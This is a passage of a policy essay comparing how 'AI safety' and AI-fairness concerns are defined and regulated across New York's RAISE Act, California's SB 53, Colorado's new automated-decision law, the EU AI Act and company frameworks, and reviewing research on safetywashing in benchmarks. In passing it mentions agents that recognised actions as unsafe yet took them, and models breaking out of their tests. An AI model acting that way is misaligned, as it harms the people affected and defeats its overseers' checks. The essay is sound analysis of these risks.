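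The title of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses both vocabularies. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as the one in California's SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions.

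The final version of New York's RAISE Act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also have a current ownership statement on file before they can operate a frontier model in the state. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but the final version has no such ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

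The word "Responsible" in the New York act's title adds nothing about fairness to the act's definition. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on bias, discrimination or consumer decisions. New York City employers' duty to have hiring software audited still comes from the city's Local Law 144.

### Colorado drops "algorithmic discrimination"

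Colorado made "algorithmic discrimination" the central term of a 2024 law that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The law never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, companies criticised it, legislators delayed it, and after a federal lawsuit the attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it while a replacement was pending.

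Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. The law firm Alston & Bird describes the state as "doing away with the concept" of algorithmic discrimination. The bill instead regulates "automated decision-making technology" when it materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. The new term describes what software does instead of naming a harm that companies had to prevent.

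In the hiring case, the employer would have to tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant could correct wrong data and ask for a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The software's developer would have to tell the employer about its limitations and the kinds of data behind it.

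But nobody would have to test the software for bias. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists the duties lawmakers removed, including reasonable care, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. EPIC calls them "safety and testing requirements", using "safety" in the broad sense that covers protection against discrimination.

Rejected applicants can still sue under the state's existing discrimination law, and the replacement makes it clearer who pays. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the developer's share is $30,000. Neither company can use a contract to pass its share to the other. If the employer used the software in a way the developer never intended or advertised, the developer generally owes nothing. The risk of paying damages gives companies some reason to test for bias, even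 without a duty to do so. But applicants can sue only after the harm has happened, and they have to suspect discrimination first.

The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Each violation can cost up to $20,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Early enforcement may be lenient, as Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objected that this statement wouldn't bind the office later.

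### Thresholds in company frameworks

Frontier developers had written safety frameworks before any state required them. In a typical framework, the company names a dangerous ability, sets the level at which it becomes unacceptable without further protection, and describes what it will do at that level. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

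Silva and Oduro find that the frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so they wouldn't require a company to act even if its model treated racial groups very differently. Silva and Oduro report two exceptions, both from 2025. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

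Removing a category from a framework can also remove a duty. OpenAI's 2023 framework set thresholds for persuasion, weapons and other dangers. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Companies often handle bias the same way, through usage rules and published test results. These measures may help, but they don't usually commit a company to withhold a model when the results are bad.

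Leaving discrimination out of company frameworks seems to be a choice about priorities more than a technical necessity, and NVIDIA and Cohere include it in theirs. The practical argument for leaving it out is that thresholds suit abilities that weaker models lack, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice even in GPT-2. But a company could set a threshold for the size of a gap between groups, as American regulators did with the four-fifths rule.

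Under state law, California and New York can penalise a large AI developer that breaks its own framework, but both define a framework as a set of procedures for managing *catastrophic* risks. They probably could not use these penalties against a developer that broke a promise about discrimination in the same document.

### The two cases compared

For the hiring software, the duties look like this:

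| Text | Who must test | Who must report | Who must stop | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Developer | Developer, to regulators | Developer, if the software doesn't comply | Whoever breaks the rules, in fines |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Nobody | Employer, to the applicant | Nobody | Violators, in penalties; employer and developer, in discrimination cases |
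| New York City's hiring law | Independent auditor | Employer, in a public summary | Employer, if it has no recent audit | Employer, in small fines |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Most company frameworks | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

For the general model that helps with a biological attack, they look like this:

| Text | Who must test | Who must report | Who must stop | Who pays |
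|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developer | Developer, after a serious incident | Developer, if the AI Office demands it | Developer, in fines |
| SB 53, in force | Large developer, by its own method | Developer, within 15 days, if harm occurs | Nobody, unless the company's framework requires it | Large developer, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer, by its own method | Developer, within 72 hours, if harm occurs | Nobody, unless the company's framework requires it | Large developer, up to $3 million for repeat violations |
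| Colorado's new law and New York City's hiring law | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Most company frameworks | Developer | Depends on the framework | Developer, if its safeguards fall short | Nobody, except through state law |

The two American frontier laws don't cover the hiring case, and the two American laws on automated decisions don't cover the biology case. Only the EU act has duties for both, in separate chapters with different starting dates. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a developer will have to report unlawful discrimination by its hiring software once the high-risk rules apply. However, a biological plot that harms nobody may not count as a serious incident.

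Some of this division is sensible, partly because lawmakers can assign each duty to whoever can best prevent the harm. An employer knows whom its software rejects, and American discrimination law existed decades before chatbots. Only the developer can properly test a new general model for dangerous knowledge before release, and few older laws required such tests.

Cases that combine features of both cause trouble. Suppose the prejudice in the hiring software comes from a frontier model, and hundreds of employers use products built on that model. California's and New York's frontier laws don't require the model's developer to look for the prejudice. Colorado's law largely exempts a developer that neither markets its model for hiring nor knows that others use it that way. Europe's code of practice calls for the developer to consider discrimination but doesn't always require a test for it. Each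 employer might then deal with its own rejected applicants while the model that all the employers depend on stays the same.

A small model built only for biology can fall outside both kinds of law. It makes no decisions about job applicants, and it is neither general enough nor large enough to count as a frontier model. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate, much lower reporting threshold for such models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent, so their narrow definition of catastrophe can leave out a model built for the subject that worries lawmakers most.

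## Whether blurred terms help or hinder governance

California's SB 53 does not cover the small biology model because legislators wrote a narrow definition. A broader definition might have covered it, but might also have left companies and officials unsure what the law required. Whether vagueness helps depends on what a term is used for. Campaigners use terms to gather a coalition, governments to set an institution's mandate, and legislators to trigger a legal duty. Most arguments for blurring or sharpening "AI safety" hold better for one of these uses than for the others.

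### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas base their case for cooperation on the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This makes sense when a practical problem can't wait and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters did not share a theory of where rights come from.

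People with different concerns can likewise support the same AI bill. One person may want rules against AI-made disinformation to protect the next election, and another because a society that can't agree on facts would handle much more powerful AI badly. One may want limits on manipulative AI because she objects to corporate surveillance, and another because he fears a future government could use it to make its own values permanent.

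Stix and Maas also worry that officials will treat quarrelling experts as rival interest groups. They cite a public dispute in 2003 that reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. They contrast it with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the treaty of 1972. A few chosen cases can't show that unity brings influence, since the treaty also depended on two governments wanting it. The missile scientists had also agreed on concrete policy goals, which is much more than sharing a vocabulary.

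The proposal gives little support to vague terms, because the policy itself has to be specific and only the reasons for it stay open. Stix and Maas give a certification scheme with named safety tests as an example of a specific policy. If the parties agree only that developers "should ensure responsible AI development", the result is a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because they stop arguing about principles but still don't change anything. Even a specific agreement may break down when a new question comes up, or end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

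The joint letter from the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, which makes three policy requests, is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. The pause letter missed a similar opportunity, because Gebru and her colleagues also wanted watermarks but couldn't sign it without endorsing its warning about "nonhuman minds".

### One definition for all harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two communities to share a concept of AI safety as well as some policies. They define AI safety broadly, as all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. Their method is conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept would be best to have, whatever people mean by the term now. They state the purposes a definition should serve and then compare candidate definitions.

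They want a definition of AI safety to explain what unites the research that everyone already counts as part of the field, and to help reduce the harm AI causes. The main rival definition limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems, and another treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

They argue that the rival definition, based on catastrophe, has weak explanatory power because most technical safety research uses existing models, and its methods don't depend on the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such things. Under the catastrophic definition, two researchers could run the same experiment, but only the one who added a paragraph about future systems would be doing AI safety. Those who add it will mostly be people who already share the field's worries.

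For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and consults anyone who knows how to prevent it. A community that considers only catastrophes, or only engineering, will sometimes miss a better project. They conclude that the broad definition is also the safest.

One objection is that a field covering everything sets no priorities, so work on catastrophes might get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such work would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that it would still come first if it prevented the most harm, and that it shouldn't otherwise.

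The argument holds only if someone can already rank a bias audit against a study of deception in future models. The two communities disagree about what evidence the ranking would need. Until they agree, whoever controls the money or the testing schedule will set the priorities. The British and American institutes also had broad mandates but left bias out of their joint tests.

The comparison also treats the AI safety community as if nobody else were working on AI's harms. A cancer hospital can turn away patients with broken legs without making a city less healthy, if another hospital treats them. A narrow field does damage when people mistake it for all work on AI's harms, for instance when a government invites only "AI safety experts" to advise on every risk from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case is strongest in such situations. A reader could reject their definition and still agree with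 their recommendations that the two communities publish in the same venues, that companies stop running separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders accept safety work that makes no claim about catastrophe.

### When "aligned" stands in for "safe"

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues for a stricter use of terms in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits. She argues that AI researchers confuse safety with a system requirement, which is a statement of what a system should do to satisfy the people who want it. She considers value alignment to be such a requirement. She uses safety to mean that a system doesn't harm people, property or the environment, and a system can cause such harm while doing exactly what its designers wanted.

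She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A system requirement might be that the car gets into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might be that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another driver, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared (for braking, a loss of about 7 km/h every second). A car that always reached its lane by forcing others to brake harder than this would meet the first requirement but violate the second.

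The confusion matters for governance because it lets developers treat a system as safe once it does what they intended. By that standard, the hiring tool that learned its employer's prejudice against women would pass. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness, since its auditors check controls against the company's own intentions.

Khlaaf goes too far in denying that alignment is part of safety. She accepts that harm can come from a failure to carry out the designers' intent, and preventing such failures is much of what alignment researchers do. Alignment can therefore contribute to safety, though it does not establish that a system is safe. She is right that a model trained to good values would still need a risk assessment.

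Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the point to test scores. They argue that good results for fairness, alignment or safety are properties of a component, whereas accidents often arise from how components, people and organisations interact. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. But the system worked differently in the new aircraft and pilots didn't know this, which led to a series of fatal accidents. Similarly, a model that passes its tests as a chatbot may be unsafe as part of a hospital's software.

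Krueger reaches a similar conclusion from inside the safety community. He had already complained that calling a system "aligned" hides whether anyone can verify the claim. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* he adds that alignment comes in degrees, that no model has ever been perfectly aligned, and that nobody knows how much alignment is enough. Current methods may also fail on much smarter systems. Even a complete technical solution might not prevent disaster, because companies could align powerful AI with the pursuit of profit.

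Khlaaf, an engineer, and Krueger, an alignment researcher, have quite different worries, but both find that the word makes a product sound safer than anyone has shown it to be. Neither measures how often it misleads regulators or customers.

A term can be precise without being narrow. Khlaaf's definition of safety covers discrimination, and her sample risk assessment rates biased output from a language model as "critical" in severity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is also broad and reasonably exact. Lawmakers and institutions can therefore consider separately how much a term should cover and how precisely to define it.

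### Safety against accidents, security against enemies

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff use a message from Alice to Bob to illustrate their distinction between unintended harm and deliberate attack. In a simplified version, Alice writes "pay 125" and adds a check number, 8, the sum of the digits. If a noisy line turns the message into "pay 135", the digits add up to 9 and Bob spots the error. But Eve, who wants more money, can change the message to "pay 925" and the check number to 16. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

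The distinction is useful because a tool that catches accidents may do nothing against an enemy, so a regulator who asks only for "safe" messages could get the wrong tool. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety rules should emphasise testing before release, while security rules should require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. They also think the distinction would help funders see which risks they are paying to reduce.

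The boundary is less clear when someone uses a general model to prepare a biological attack. Lin and colleagues would call this a security problem because the user means harm. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. If the model answers the user's questions without being attacked, she would class the harm as a safety problem. Both definitions are precise, but they put the same case in different fields, so a law that used either word without defining it would still lead to disputes.

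Researchers have no single concise definition of safety either, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. Participants used the word for keeping a machine within set limits, for resisting attackers, and for behaving in ways that people can understand and trust. They agreed that context matters. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. They also listed separate standards and guidance for cars, aircraft and medical devices, which suggests that exact definitions may be easier to write for one industry than for AI as a whole.

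Lin and colleagues accept that the broad sense of "AI safety" can suit public debate and high-level policy. They want precision mainly where people have to choose a defence, a rule or a research programme.

### Safetywashing

The most detailed evidence that loose use of "safety" can mislead comes from the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. It defines "safetywashing" as presenting work as safety research, intentionally or not, when the work improves safety no more than it improves a model's other qualities.

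They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. A statistical method called principal component analysis found the weighted combination of these scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71% of all the variation, and Ren and colleagues used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

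ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value near 1 means a developer could probably raise the "safety" score just by building a more capable model. A negative value means more capable models tend to do worse.

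| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Oversight of very capable models | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Fair decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
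| Lack of dangerous biological knowledge | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, including ETHICS, which two of the researchers had helped to create. Alignment benchmarks tended to track capability, while several bias benchmarks did not, although a critic of AI ethics might have expected the reverse.

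Their analysis of calibration shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the second scores 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or about 0.05. The second appears better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across real language models, the Brier score had a correlation of about 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

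Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. Work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is treated as safety research because of who did it, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

A quality can be valuable even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, patients benefit regardless of who gets credit. But a developer who would have built the larger model anyway has done nothing extra for safety, and the same model may also contain more information about weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly observes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design a weapon.

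The study also exposes a weakness in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which depends on what a project aims to do. Any company can say it aims to reduce harm. Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety by goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability. That standard is harder to fake, but it would exclude some work that does prevent harm.

Later studies support the warning more than the exact list. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks described as measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks labelled as tests of ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with capability tests than with one another.

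One bias test, BBQ, tells a model that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model. They caution that weak agreement between safety tests may mean that safety has many parts rather than that the tests are bad.

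Tests of agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked first at not completing harmful tasks but last at recognising harmless records of agents' behaviour, 96% of which it called unsafe. The benchmark for harmful tasks counts failed attempts as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

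A program that labeled every record unsafe would score 0.69 on F1, the headline measure of the records test, which is higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of the records it flags that are actually unsafe. The program would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of the records it flagged would be unsafe because that is their share of the test, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527).

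*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that in several studies agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that scores on a test of moral knowledge correlated with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour did not. Even so, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), the well-known HELM Safety suite averages five benchmarks into one score, which people commonly read as a measure of how safe a model is. A regulator who set a minimum for such a score would be relying on a blurred term expressed as a number.

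### Coalitions, mandates and duties

Vague terms are most useful for building coalitions. At Bletchley, 28 countries that disagreed about much else could all sign a text about safe AI, and a demand for exact definitions might have left the summit with no declaration. But the signatories could then act on it in different ways, or not at all. A coalition can also name both of its subjects instead of using one vague term, as the letter with Encode Justice shows. A blurred term is therefore useful mainly when the parties can't agree on anything more specific.

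An institution's mandate needs to be broad enough for staff to take up dangers the founders didn't foresee, such as models that break out of their tests. But it should also list specific subjects, so that outsiders can see when officials drop one. The British institute's founding plan named bias, so readers could see in 2025 that the institute had dropped it. This would have been much harder to show if the plan had promised only "safe AI".

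Vague terms do the most damage in legal duties, because they give power to whoever interprets them. Europe's code of practice largely leaves developers to judge whether discrimination is a systemic risk, and companies will help write the standards for the accord's audits. In both cases, companies have some control over how strict their own obligations are.

Yet lawmakers can't list every danger in advance, so an exact list has gaps, as the small biology model shows. In American employment law, the Supreme Court set no number for deciding when a hiring test is unlawful, and federal agencies later supplied one in guidelines, the four-fifths rule. Employers didn't get to choose what the standard meant. An open-ended duty can work if a court or regulator has the power, staff and information to make it specific. But it is vulnerable to a change of government, and federal agencies now want to withdraw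 those guidelines.

### Did a shared word spread the damage in 2025?

One fear about blurred terms is that an attack on one community's work will also hit the other's. The renamings of 2025 offer a rough test of this fear, and some evidence supports it. Vance's complaint about safety was more about content moderation than about AI escaping human control, yet institutes that tested AI models for weapons risks had "safety" removed from their names. NIST also deleted both communities' preferred terms in one edit.

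The British and American institutes kept testing AI models for weapons risks, and Britain started a fund for alignment research, but both institutes dropped discrimination as a focus. This suggests that officials could tell the subjects apart. If the shared word had caused most of the damage, both kinds of work should have suffered about equally.

Separate terms don't seem to have protected fairness either. NIST deleted "AI fairness" even though it was already a distinct term. Colorado's lawmakers dropped "algorithmic discrimination", one of the ethics community's most specific terms, and the federal hiring guidelines now under attack are decades older than the phrase "AI safety". Opponents objected to what these rules required. Because of the shared word, the safety community probably lost a convenient name and some goodwill in Washington, while the ethics community gained very little protection.

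The two governments are allies and acted within a few months of each other, so their decisions are not independent cases, and nobody can know how 2025 would have gone with different vocabulary. A narrower use of "safety" might have kept the word out of the argument about censorship, but it might equally have made the work on bias easier to cut and led to earlier cuts.

### The case for staying apart

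Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more work on shared problems, but they also give reasons not to merge the two communities. Separate groups can follow independent lines of inquiry without being forced to compromise. Researchers who stay out of the quarrel may also protect their funding from political polarisation. The events of 2025 only weakly support the second reason, because politicians grouped the two fields together even though most researchers in each already ignored the other.

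The argument from independence is better. Each community has caught things that the other might have missed. Alignment researchers took seriously the possibility that models would escape their limits when some prominent ethics researchers thought it absurd. Ethics researchers asked whose preferences a model should follow years before companies had to choose. Either concern could have failed to meet a single field's standard of evidence. The drawback of separation, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, is that people reinvent each other's ideas and pay too little attention to problems that lie between the fields.

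Harding and Kirk-Giannini's plan for shared conferences and teams needn't remove this diversity, since an auditor and an alignment researcher can attend the same meeting and keep their own methods. But their disagreement is useful only if they notice it. When both call a model "aligned", the auditor may mean that it treats applicants as the law requires, while the alignment researcher means that it has no hidden goals. They may then leave the meeting thinking they agree, without having asked for each other's evidence.
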